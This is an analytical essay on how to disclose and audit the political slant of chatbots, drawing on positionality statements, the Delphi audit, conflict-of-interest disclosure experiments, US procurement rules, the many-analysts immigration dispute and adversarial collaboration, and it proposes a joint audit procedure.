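How researchers use positionality statements matters as much as whether a good one is possible. *Disclosure without Engagement* (Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, 2025) reviewed every such statement from 2018 to 2024 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The number rose dramatically in 2024, after the programme chairs recommended them. Some statements were thoughtful, but some researchers listed aspects of their identity without discussing how these might have affected the research,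 and others used identity to excuse their choices of method. Researchers overall also wrote notably little about how working for industry might have influenced them.

That last omission is telling, because most readers would want to know when someone writing about bias in an AI company's products works for that company. A statement can discuss gender and nationality at length without mentioning this conflict of interest.

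Schroeder and colleagues worry most that disclosure alone encourages readers to rely on stereotypes. If an author discloses only that he is a Catholic from Texas, a reader may guess wrong about his views on abortion. They want conferences to protect researchers who face risks from disclosing, and to test whether efforts to encourage reflection work.

### A position for the model

Some scholars want to extend the idea from researchers to AI systems. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe Conti and Seele's proposal that programmers set out their assumptions and political biases in an "AI Positionality Statement" that users of the product can read. Murray-Rust and colleagues go further and suggest talking about a language model's positionality instead of its bias.

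They object to the word "bias" because it means a departure from some standard, and people often don't say which standard they mean. A hiring system can be biased relative to a law against discrimination, but they argue that there is no comparable standard for a chatbot discussing abortion. They cite Ghosh and Wilson's review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82 percent of which gave no working definition of the term. "Positionality", by contrast, starts from the assumption that every answer comes from some position, which people can then identify and contest.

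Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a model's position as building up in layers, from the training text through post-training and the system prompt to the conversation itself. They think it makes sense to ask where a chatbot's answers come from, because users often treat the answers as a person's speech and trust them more than they should. They don't claim that models are people or that anyone can hold models responsible for what they write.

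The proposal helps with a problem found in tests of Grok, where the same chatbot could be to the right of its rivals and still left of centre. The phrase "to the right of Claude on deportation" specifies the comparison being made, which is unclear from "biased" alone. But the claim that nothing provides a standard goes too far, because people can agree on one for a particular purpose. They might agree, for example, that a chatbot should write equally good essays for and against legal abortion. A chatbot that refused to write one of those essays would then depart from the standard.

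The new word could also give companies an excuse. If every system has a position, a company caught slanting its chatbot can say that the chatbot merely has one too. Murray-Rust and colleagues would presumably answer that somebody has to take responsibility for the position and accept challenges to it. But a company could still publish an account of its chatbot's outlook that didn't match the chatbot's behaviour, and only testing the chatbot would reveal the mismatch.

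### What an opponent could rerun

*Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023) declares a political outlook and also reports a careful test. Rystrøm audited Delphi, an AI model, from the standpoint of data feminism, a movement that uses feminist ideas to challenge unjust power in data science. The Allen Institute for AI had trained Delphi on large collections of moral judgements by paid online crowd workers. Given a statement, Delphi assigns probabilities to "yes", "no" and "neutral" as answers to whether the statement is ethical. Rystrøm tested whether these answers matched a national consensus, as Delphi's developers had claimed, or matched the views of some political groups more than others.

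He took his data from ISideWith, a website that recommends parties to Americans after they answer yes-or-no questions. It publishes the totals by party. Rystrøm turned its questions on social issues into statements, such as "Hate speech should be protected under the First Amendment", and used GPT-3.5 to reword them, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer. He then scored how well Delphi matched each party on each issue:

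alignment = 1 − |share of the party answering yes − Delphi's yes share|

Suppose that 80 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans say yes to a statement, and that Delphi's figure is 70 percent. Delphi's alignment is then 0.9 with Democrats and 0.7 with Republicans.

Across the real issues, Delphi's alignment was 0.11 higher with Democrats than with ISideWith users as a whole and 0.14 lower with Republicans, a gap of about 25 percentage points between the two parties. Its alignment with the small left-wing Peace and Freedom Party was 0.12 higher than with users as a whole. Delphi's alignment with eight of the 12 parties differed significantly from the overall average.

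Rystrøm also checked whether Delphi's uncertainty was higher on issues that divide Americans. He measured division by multiplying the share saying yes by the share saying no, then by four, so an even split scores 1 and a 90 to 10 split scores 0.36. He found no relationship between this score and Delphi's uncertainty, which was usually low.

A conservative could repeat all of this without accepting any feminist theory. She would need access to Delphi, which one of its developers set up for Rystrøm, and she might well change some of his choices, such as wording every statement in the affirmative. If Delphi tends to answer yes, and if Democrats would agree with most of the statements, part of its match with Democrats could come from the wording. Reversing half the statements would test that.

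She might also question whether the formula measures the right thing. Rystrøm treats Delphi's probability as a prediction of the share of people who would say yes, but a model can be 95 percent confident that something is ethical without implying that 95 percent of people agree. ISideWith's users are also probably not typical Americans, so, as Rystrøm acknowledges, it is hard to tell how much of the apparent slant comes from Delphi and how much from the website.

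Rystrøm argues that large collections of preferences amplify majority views and drown out marginalised groups, and that calling the result neutral shifts power towards those who already dominate. He grants that Delphi's left-wing lean fits the complaint about "woke AI", but says it "misses the broader point". Rerunning the test wouldn't tell the conservative whether this interpretation is right. She could look at the same figures and conclude that Delphi's training data drowned out Republicans, who make up a large part of the country.

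Rystrøm answers that the crowd workers were probably younger and more female than the country as a whole, so most of them could hold a view that most Americans don't. That could explain the lean, but it fits the conservative's account about as well as Rystrøm's. Choosing between the two accounts requires a view about which groups lack power and whether a model should compensate for that.

Rystrøm's standpoint did improve one part of the study. Data feminists ask who is missing from a dataset, and he accordingly discusses how internet users tend to be younger, richer and better educated than other people. This is roughly the knowing use of a standpoint that Karhulahti has in mind. It helped because it led to a specific criticism that anyone can check and that a conservative should want to know about too.

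Delphi was an experimental model that few people used, so the result is weak evidence about today's chatbots. Companies also don't always give researchers the probabilities that Rystrøm's method needs.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

A declaration of politics may prove little, and experiments on financial conflicts of interest suggest that declarations can sometimes do harm.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars properly suggested a figure to them. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the estimators learned of this conflict in one version of the experiment but not in another.

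Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their estimates averaged about $18, compared with $17 among estimators who didn't know about the conflict and $14 among those whose adviser had none. They also earned less than the estimators who didn't know.

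Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount what they said. Others may have felt morally free to push their own interests because they had given fair warning.

Later experiments had more mixed results. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice, since refusing it could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) state their result in the title of their paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that having to disclose conflicts led many advisers to avoid them when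 they could.

These experiments involved money and human advisers, so they are only suggestive about political chatbots. The social pressure probably matters less with a chatbot, because users needn't worry about insulting it. But the moral licence could well carry over. A team that has labelled its chatbot "conservative" may feel free to make it more one-sided than it would otherwise have dared, and users may not discount its answers enough. Fisher and colleagues likewise warn that biased models can influence even people who know about the bias.

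*Nothing to Declare* suggests, more hopefully, that a company required to publish its system prompt may delete an instruction it would be embarrassed to defend. Disclosure would then help even users who never read the prompt.

### Disclosure as policy

Some American conservatives want to make disclosure compulsory. In *AI Transparency*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, asks Congress to require the largest developers to publish a "system specification" for their models. It would cover the values they intend a model to have, their policies for different kinds of content, the model's known limitations, and changes made after the initial training. Frontier developers would also have to publish their test methods and results, including results on ideological neutrality, and the law would protect employees who reported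 violations.

The institute compares the values to the setting on a dial. It doesn't want the government to choose the setting, but argues that "the American people deserve to know where the dial is set". Customers could then switch to another product, and people suing a company could compare its practices with its competitors'.

The plan is stronger because it calls for test results as well as statements of intent. The institute says that political bias can emerge from training text and human ratings without anyone explicitly coding it in, and developers can't disclose a slant they don't know about. The institute also complains that even OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules lack the detail needed to check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

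The institute is less careful with a declaration that suits its case. After Trump announced new tariffs in April 2025, critics accused his team of using ChatGPT to calculate them. The investor Paul Graham suggested to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that OpenAI should bias the model towards "better policies", and Altman replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". The institute presents this as evidence that executives deliberately bias their models. Altman might have been joking, and even if he meant it, his reply doesn't show what OpenAI did next. Comparing ChatGPT's answers on tariffs before and after the exchange would give far better evidence.

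The federal government has tied disclosure to its purchases of language models. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output unless those judgements are prompted by the user or "readily accessible to the end user". The order also requires official guidance to let vendors meet that principle's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents.

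On its own, that passage would let a company sell the government a model with deliberate political judgements built in, as long as the company disclosed them. But the same principle begins by requiring models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", with no exception for disclosure, so a lawyer could argue for either reading. Disclosure also doesn't excuse a breach of the truth-seeking principle, so Gab couldn't make Arya acceptable by publishing its instruction to call the Holocaust narrative exaggerated.

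The word "intentionally" leaves a larger gap. If a model leans left because of its training text, its developers may not have intentionally encoded anything and so have no hidden judgement to disclose. Much of the slant in mainstream chatbots probably arises this way.

The guidance came that December from Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, keeps the exception for judgements that users can readily see, but doesn't repeat the instruction that vendors may comply through disclosure. Agencies have to collect enough information to decide for themselves whether a model complies. At a minimum, they must ask for:

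- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, system or data
- resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

None of these has to include a test of political slant. An agency can ask for more, including system prompts and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, if it thinks the use calls for it. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where they can. The guidance expires after two years unless his office extends it.

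Some agencies have gone beyond disclosure. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) gave its contracting officers a clause to put in contracts. Under the clause, a system may not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The clause omits the exception for judgements that users can readily see, although the letter's definitions mention it. Contractors must test for bias, correct at their own expense any material bias the government finds, and recheck compliance every year.

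A contractor therefore can't satisfy the clause by announcing that its chatbot is conservative. Of these rules, the clause comes closest to requiring evidence about behaviour. But its ban on disadvantaging any viewpoint, taken literally, would require a system to treat the view that vaccines don't work as favourably as the view that they do, which conflicts with the clause's accuracy requirement. Contractors also have to hand over their test methods and results only when the government asks, and the clause gives the public no right to see them.

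The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, took a different approach. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency's final clause drops most of the language about unbiased AI principles, along with a draft ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued its own guidance days later to support the two principles.

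Critics of the earlier drafts were partly relieved. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that the shorter clause leaves less room for "political weaponization", though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Contractors must still supply, on request, documents and test methods tied to the unbiased AI principles, which the clause no longer lists.

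McSherry makes the same complaint about the clause that Murray-Rust and colleagues make about "bias", since the clause names no standard for an answer to depart from. The 2025 order gives some indication of one, because it lists "systemic racism" among the concepts that it associates with diversity programmes and is meant to keep out of AI. If a chatbot told a government nurse that racism contributes to deaths in childbirth, an official could flag the answer as ideology, while a progressive doctor would call it a research finding. Publishing the vendor's entire system prompt would not settle which of them was right.

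## Do researchers with opposed politics reach the same answer from the same data?

A government official and a progressive doctor may never agree on whether a chatbot's answer about racism is ideology or research. They could still analyse the same few thousand answers and compare their figures, but the figures might differ. Analysing data requires choices, such as whether to count a refusal as a neutral answer, and people with opposed politics may choose differently. The most relevant evidence comes from an experiment in which social scientists studied immigration.

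### One hypothesis, 73 teams

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) asked each of 73 teams (161 researchers in total) to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies.

Before the analysis began, the organisers asked the researchers to rate whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher (0) or more relaxed (6). Nearly half chose 5 or 6. Only 7.7 percent chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0.

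The teams received data from the International Social Survey Program, which asks people in many countries whether the government should be responsible for six things, including health care for the sick and a job for everyone who wants one. They also received immigration figures for each country. Every team first reproduced a well-known study that had found no effect. Each team then designed the test it considered best and submitted a plan before running it. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result.

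One team decided the data couldn't test the hypothesis, and another team's models failed to produce any numbers. The other 71 teams, with 158 researchers, produced 1,253 estimates. A little over half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were clearly negative, and 17 percent were clearly positive. The teams also wrote 89 conclusions, because some treated two measures of immigration separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and called it untestable in 12.

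Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the differences. They identified 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, but the main ones explained only 2.6 percent of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' characteristics, including expertise and views on immigration, explained at most 1.2 percent. About 95 percent remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues concluded that many small choices, some of which researchers barely notice making, can add up to very different results.

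If that is right, two conservatives could disagree with each other about as much as either would with a progressive, so a disagreement between auditors from opposite sides wouldn't show that politics caused it.

### Politics through the choice of method

The Harvard economist George Borjas downloaded the public data and suspected that politics mattered more than the 2022 analysis had estimated. That analysis held researchers' methods constant when estimating the effect of their views, but researchers might choose their methods partly because of their politics.

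Suppose that teams choose between two methods, one that always gives +0.04 and one that always gives −0.04. Nine out of ten pro-immigration teams use the first, and nine out of ten anti-immigration teams use the second. The pro-immigration teams then average +0.032 and the anti-immigration teams −0.032. But teams that use the same method get identical results, so an analysis that holds the method constant would show that politics makes no difference.

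Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. They called a team pro-immigration if more than half of its members had chosen 5 or 6, and anti-immigration if at least one had chosen 1 or 2. They counted the two teams that met both conditions as pro-immigration. A positive estimate means that immigration increases support for social programmes.

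| Type of team | Number of teams | Average estimate | Difference from moderate teams after adjustment | Average score from peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | +0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | – | +0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | +0.03 |

The simple averages of the pro- and anti-immigration teams' estimates differ by only 0.033. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for academic discipline, team size, statistical skill and experience with the topic, the gap was 0.085 (standard error 0.031), equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the adjusted estimates.

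The anti-immigration and pro-immigration teams differed more in their extreme estimates than in their averages. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9 percent were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8 percent of the pro-immigration teams'.

Borjas and Breznau attribute about two-thirds of the adjusted gap to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge the survey's questions into a single score
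- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of choices with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. No single choice mattered much by itself, so a reader who checked the choices one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

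Other participants had rated each team's methods without seeing its results, and they gave the moderate teams the highest scores. This could mean that strong views lead to worse research, or that reviewers prefer conventional methods. Borjas and Breznau accept that an unconventional method may be closer to the truth.

They call their findings exploratory. Nobody can randomly assign researchers their politics, and some participants who opposed immigration may have hidden this from the organisers. Even in their main model, politics and all the other team characteristics together explain only about 7 percent of the variation. So the new analysis is compatible with much of the old one, since politics may have shifted the average while most of the disagreement came from something else.

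It's also debatable which result a supporter of immigration would want. Borjas and Breznau treat support for social programmes as a sign of social cohesion, so they regard a positive estimate as good news about immigration. A commenter on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for those programmes. According to the supplementary materials, the researchers' views on immigration barely correlated (−0.08) with whether they expected the hypothesis to be true.

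### The dispute over four teams

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduce the published figures but argue that those figures depend on three questionable choices.

The most important choice is how Borjas and Breznau coded the teams' disciplines. Adjusting for discipline means, roughly, comparing teams with similar academic backgrounds. If a team is the only one in its category, it has no similar team to be compared with, so its results add nothing to the estimated effect of politics. Four teams effectively dropped out this way, and their 80 estimates went against the claim that politics had shaped the results. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to bring these teams back in, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

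They also object that Borjas and Breznau measured the outcome and weighted the estimates differently from the 2022 analysis. When Auspurg and Brüderl used the 2022 approach, they again found no significant effect. In a wider check, which the blog post quotes, they ran 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect of politics in 81. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

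Another objection is that the link between politics and results only becomes clear after adjusting for discipline. Statisticians call this pattern suppression, and Auspurg and Brüderl warn that it often indicates a badly specified model. Borjas and Breznau had explained that they adjusted for discipline because training in it can affect both a researcher's politics and preferred methods. That is a sensible reason to adjust, but it doesn't explain why discipline would have hidden most of the effect.

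In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply that Auspurg and Brüderl have presented no new evidence that warrants a correction, and they call the claim of a coding error "simply false". In a version of the reply posted in June, Breznau and Borjas add that their critics may be biased themselves, since the two have checked more than ten studies and found fault with every one.

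In *Friends Don't Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) makes a similar accusation against Borjas, saying that his analyses always seem to find immigration worse than other economists think it is. Neither accusation helps much in deciding whether the four teams belong in the comparison, which is a statistical question. People who check other researchers' work may pick studies they already doubt, and an economist with a history of errors can still be right this time.

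In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman mocks Borjas and Breznau for loosening the threshold for marking results as significant with a star, from the usual 5 percent to 10 percent in their article and 20 percent in their reply. Several commenters responded that 10 percent is normal in economics. Gelman would rather Borjas and Breznau said openly that their data are noisy. He also rejects treating an estimate as zero because it misses a threshold, which weakens any reading of the 81 versions as proof that politics had no effect.

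By early December 2026 neither side had conceded, and *Science Advances*, which published the article, did not appear to have corrected it. The evidence that politics shaped the estimates is weak, because it depends on how one sorts 71 teams by discipline. But with only nine anti-immigration teams, the experiment could easily miss a modest effect. Even if we accept Borjas and Breznau's model, their margin of error allows a gap from about 0.02 to 0.15.

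The researchers in this argument themselves reached opposite answers from the same data. Both pairs tried to guard against this by running many versions of their analysis. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found a significant effect of politics in 88 percent of them, using the 10 percent threshold. Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 96 percent of theirs. Each pair decided for itself which versions were reasonable enough to include.

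Breznau and Borjas write in *City Journal* that open data made their collaboration possible, and it also allowed Auspurg and Brüderl to find the four missing teams. But sharing data without agreeing on the analysis left everyone free to choose their own methods. The original teams' advance plans didn't prevent this, because each team wrote its own. Such plans can stop researchers from changing their method after an unwelcome result, but opponents can still start with different methods.

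### Opponents who design a study together

Heterodox Academy, which promotes a wider range of viewpoints in universities, read Borjas and Breznau's result as support for "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents design and run a study together. The immigration experiment didn't test whether this works, since the researchers formed their own teams and nobody asked opponents to cooperate. Other researchers have tried adversarial collaboration.

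The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the method after a friendly dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. Kahneman recalls in *Adversarial Collaboration* that they disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect they were studying. He would design an experiment and get her to agree beforehand that a certain result would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a way within minutes to reconcile it with her view. He did the same when her tests contradicted his theory.

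He called this the "15 IQ point benefit". People accept the test because they find it hard to reason forward from their theory to a result they don't expect. Once they know the result, they can much more easily work backward and, in good faith, find a small change to the theory that accounts for it.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, presented adversarial collaboration as a new way to settle scientific disputes. Both sides agree on the tests and run them with an arbiter's help. An *Erratum* (2001) corrected the claim that the method was new, because Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had worked with Edwin Locke in much the same way on an earlier dispute about goal setting.

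Mellers arbitrated between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed about a famous puzzle. After reading a description of a woman called Linda, many people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if researchers asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities. He also thought some participants took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, and he proposed clearer wording.

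Kahneman remembers the project as slow and sometimes unpleasant, because both men wanted to win and didn't entirely trust each other. Both also made predictions that turned out wrong. The dispute continued to produce mixed results long afterwards. FORRT, which records replications, lists a 2021 attempt in which people still made the mistake about Linda, and the clearer wording didn't explain it, but they didn't make the same mistake about another character, James.

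A dispute about regret had a clearer outcome. Kahneman had claimed that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do, but Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec had found that old people spend more time regretting what they didn't do. Kahneman replied that this kind of regret is wistful, not intense. An experiment the three ran together showed that it is mostly wistful but can be intense, so neither side was completely right.

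Gary Klein admired expert intuition and Kahneman distrusted it, but after six or seven years of working together they agreed on three conditions under which people should trust an expert's hunch. Their attitudes toward experts didn't change, and Kahneman still enjoyed seeing them fail.

Opponents have also used adversarial collaboration on political questions. *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry* (Bowes et al., 2023) brought together psychologists who disagreed about how political views relate to rigid thinking. Some expected more rigidity among conservatives, some expected more at both political extremes, and others expected little difference overall. They jointly concluded, in the words of the paper's subtitle, that "The Answer Depends on the Question".

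### How often people change their minds

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people who had worked on completed adversarial collaborations. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34 percent reported a change and 24 percent reported none. The other 41 percent said in various ways that it was complicated. Some had learned when each side's theory holds, and one objected that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

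Nobody said the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own, and five people complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. It's unlikely that everyone's theory did at least as well as their opponent's, so some of them probably judged the results in favor of their own theory.

The respondents were much more positive about the work itself. Most thought it was better than their other research, and nobody thought it was worse. Serious conflict was rare, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, although nine of them had reservations. These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. People whose collaborations collapsed might be less positive.

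The arbiters' comments are most relevant to the immigration experiment. They had watched each side propose the choices it would have made alone, and thought those choices would often have led to confident, contradictory conclusions. Working with opponents produced more careful methods and more modest claims. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so that she couldn't favour a side.

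### The objections

The most practical objection is the effort involved. Opponents have to agree on definitions and methods before they start, and most participants found this harder than ordinary research. Taking six or seven years may be acceptable for a paper about intuition, but a chatbot can go through many versions in that time.

The method also depends on people's willingness to take part. Kahneman once offered to work with two former friends who had attacked one of his papers, and they turned him down at first because one of them thought a controversy would be more interesting. When he and Klein began working together, people on both sides objected. In politics, the people with the strongest views may be the least willing to cooperate, and a study by moderates might not persuade them.

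One participant told Isch and colleagues that the format encourages the idea that an argument has exactly two sides. Other critics doubt that one experiment can decide between rival theories in a complicated subject. Kahneman's protocol partly addresses this doubt by having both sides accept in advance that the initial study will be inconclusive, and by letting each propose another experiment afterwards. The further experiments can test any new explanation the losing side offers, but they make the project longer.

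Supporters of adversarial collaborations can promise too much. *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, by Mayo, discusses a 2025 article in *American Scientist* that says these projects can help repair trust in science. Isch and colleagues surveyed only participants, so their results can't show whether the public trusts such research more. Several participants became more sceptical of behavioural science after seeing how easily researchers can design an experiment to support their own argument.

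Nor can a joint study settle a disagreement about values, such as whether a country should let more immigrants in.

Kahneman expected few people to change their minds. He predicted that scientists in a set of large, carefully planned collaborations on consciousness would break their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. He still valued the method, because other people can often see that a theory is in trouble before its supporters admit it. For example, when other laboratories failed to reproduce famous experiments on how subtle cues change behaviour, the original researchers never conceded, but according to Kahneman, everyone now knows that a graduate student would be unwise to stake a career on such a study.

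## How could opponents audit the same system by one procedure?

Adversarial collaborations can take years, while AI companies replace their chatbots every few months. Opponents who want to audit a chatbot could still borrow the central idea of agreeing on the test before anyone sees the result.

### Why an opponent's criticism helps

In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, the philosopher Helen Longino makes an influential argument for involving opponents. She points out that data support a hypothesis only when combined with assumptions. For example, if people with more of a certain hormone behave differently, that is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if we assume that hormones drive behaviour and aren't just a by-product of something else. Researchers rarely state such assumptions because they take them for granted, which is how social and political values can get into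 careful work.

Auditors can disagree about whether an answer is slanted because they disagree about what a fair answer is. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about abortion after twelve weeks with six sentences about women's health and two about the fetus. An auditor who thinks a fair answer gives each side equal space will see evidence of a slant, but one who thinks it should concentrate on what a pregnant woman needs to know will see nothing wrong.

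Longino's remedy is criticism from people who don't share the assumption. When everyone in a community shares one, she warns, even good checking won't expose it, and surviving the checks may strengthen it. For criticism to work, she thinks a community needs four things:

- places where people can publish criticism
- members who respond to criticism and sometimes change their views
- public standards that critics can appeal to and can also challenge
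- "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, which roughly means judging an objection on its merits, with some allowance for expertise, whoever raised it

A company that tests its own chatbot can go some way towards the first three, but it alone decides which objections to act on.

Longino doesn't promise that criticism will lead to the truth. She thinks people can keep an assumption that a critic has shown to be optional, provided they admit that it is optional and are less confident. The auditors in the example could therefore keep their different ideas of a fair answer, as long as they reported which idea produced which score.

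Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity of this kind amounts to agreement about local standards, so Longino's reason for wanting diversity is political. The objection is serious where a question has a correct answer. A Democrat and a Republican might agree on a false figure for the number of abortions, but their agreement wouldn't make it true. The objection matters less for slant, because every known way to measure slant depends on people's judgements at some point. A shared audit should check facts against the evidence and use the opposing panels only to judge slant.

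### The procedure in order

Suppose a company's founders openly support abortion rights and the company calls its chatbot even-handed, but a group of conservatives doubts that it is. The two sides could audit the chatbot as follows.

1. They fix the system. The plan names the model version, the system prompt, whether reasoning and web search are on, and whether the testers use the consumer app or the developer interface. The company keeps that version available until the audit is over. When Anthropic compared rival models in 2025, it ran Grok 4 with reasoning on and a system prompt, but GPT-5 with little reasoning and no system prompt. It warned that such differences might affect the scores.

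2. Both sides write questions. Each might write 40, with another 20 taken from what people really ask. Neither side can veto the other's questions, but it can mark some as unfair, and the report then gives the results with and without them.

3. They agree on scoring and on what would count against each side. A panel of left-leaning raters and a panel of right-leaning raters will each mark every answer as slanted left, slanted right or unslanted. The company promises to stop calling the chatbot even-handed if the panels agree on a slant in one direction more than twice as often as in the other. The conservatives have been saying that most of its answers lean left, and they promise to withdraw that claim unless both panels see a left slant in more than half of them.

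4. They register the plan. They deposit a dated public copy, including the analysis code and the number of times they will repeat each question, before they generate any answers. The teams in the immigration experiment each wrote their own plan, whereas here there is only one.

5. They hide the source of the answers. Raters don't learn which company made the chatbot or which side wrote the question. The testers mix in answers from rival chatbots and remove giveaways such as a chatbot's name.

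6. They publish every output, rating and line of code, including the results that embarrass them.

7. They let other people rerun the audit, which means keeping the tested version available for some months afterwards.

8. The company responds to each finding by a set date. It can promise a change or explain why it thinks the answer is right, but it can't ignore the finding. The conservatives have to respond as well if the results go against them.

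The sample of real questions matters because political arguments about chatbots can give a misleading picture of how people use them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 percent of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting. Only about 0.01 percent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked, for example, where a candidate stood on an issue. An audit made up only of "who should I vote for?" questions would test a request that hardly any of these users made.

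Opponents who agree on the wording of a scoring rule can still apply it differently. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 and Claude scored a sample of 250 prompts for even-handedness. Claude marked down a pair of answers if one made its case in detail and the other only said the issue was complex, but GPT-5 sometimes passed such a pair. The two judges differed most over Meta's Llama 4. Human opponents would probably run into the same problem, so they should score a few dozen practice answers together, using a version of the system they don't plan to audit, and settle their differences before they register anything.

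The two sides would do most of their arguing in the second and third steps, and it could easily last for months. But they would only need to do this once. When the company released a new version, they could apply the same plan to fresh questions, which makes the method much more practical for chatbots than starting a new collaboration each time.

### Tests that already use parts of it

Companies and researchers already carry out most of these steps, though not together. Four large tests differ in who chose the questions and who judged the answers:

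| Test | Size | Who chose the questions | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 500 prompts | OpenAI | GPT-5 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 1,350 pairs of prompts, six models | Anthropic | Claude, with checks by GPT-5 |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025 | 30 questions, 24 models | The researchers, with some suggested by respondents | 10,007 Americans |
| Forum AI, 2026 | 3,136 prompts, four chatbots | Forum AI, using data from online sources | AI judges calibrated to bipartisan experts |

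OpenAI took 100 topics from the main American parties' platforms and from cultural disputes, and wrote five questions on each, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On the Mexican border, for example, the charged liberal question is worded as a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one as a claim that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

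A conservative co-author might have questioned some of the prompts. In one set, the charged liberal question accuses conservatives of using family values to strip women of their rights, while the charged conservative one asks why young women think of children as a curse. Those are different subjects, so a difference between the answers might have nothing to do with the asker's politics.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so an opponent would first want to agree on which responses to count in the total. If ChatGPT's users ask about politics as often as Claude's American users do, 0.01 percent of all responses is very roughly 0.2 percent of the political ones. If all the biased responses were about elections, they would make up about 2 percent of election responses.

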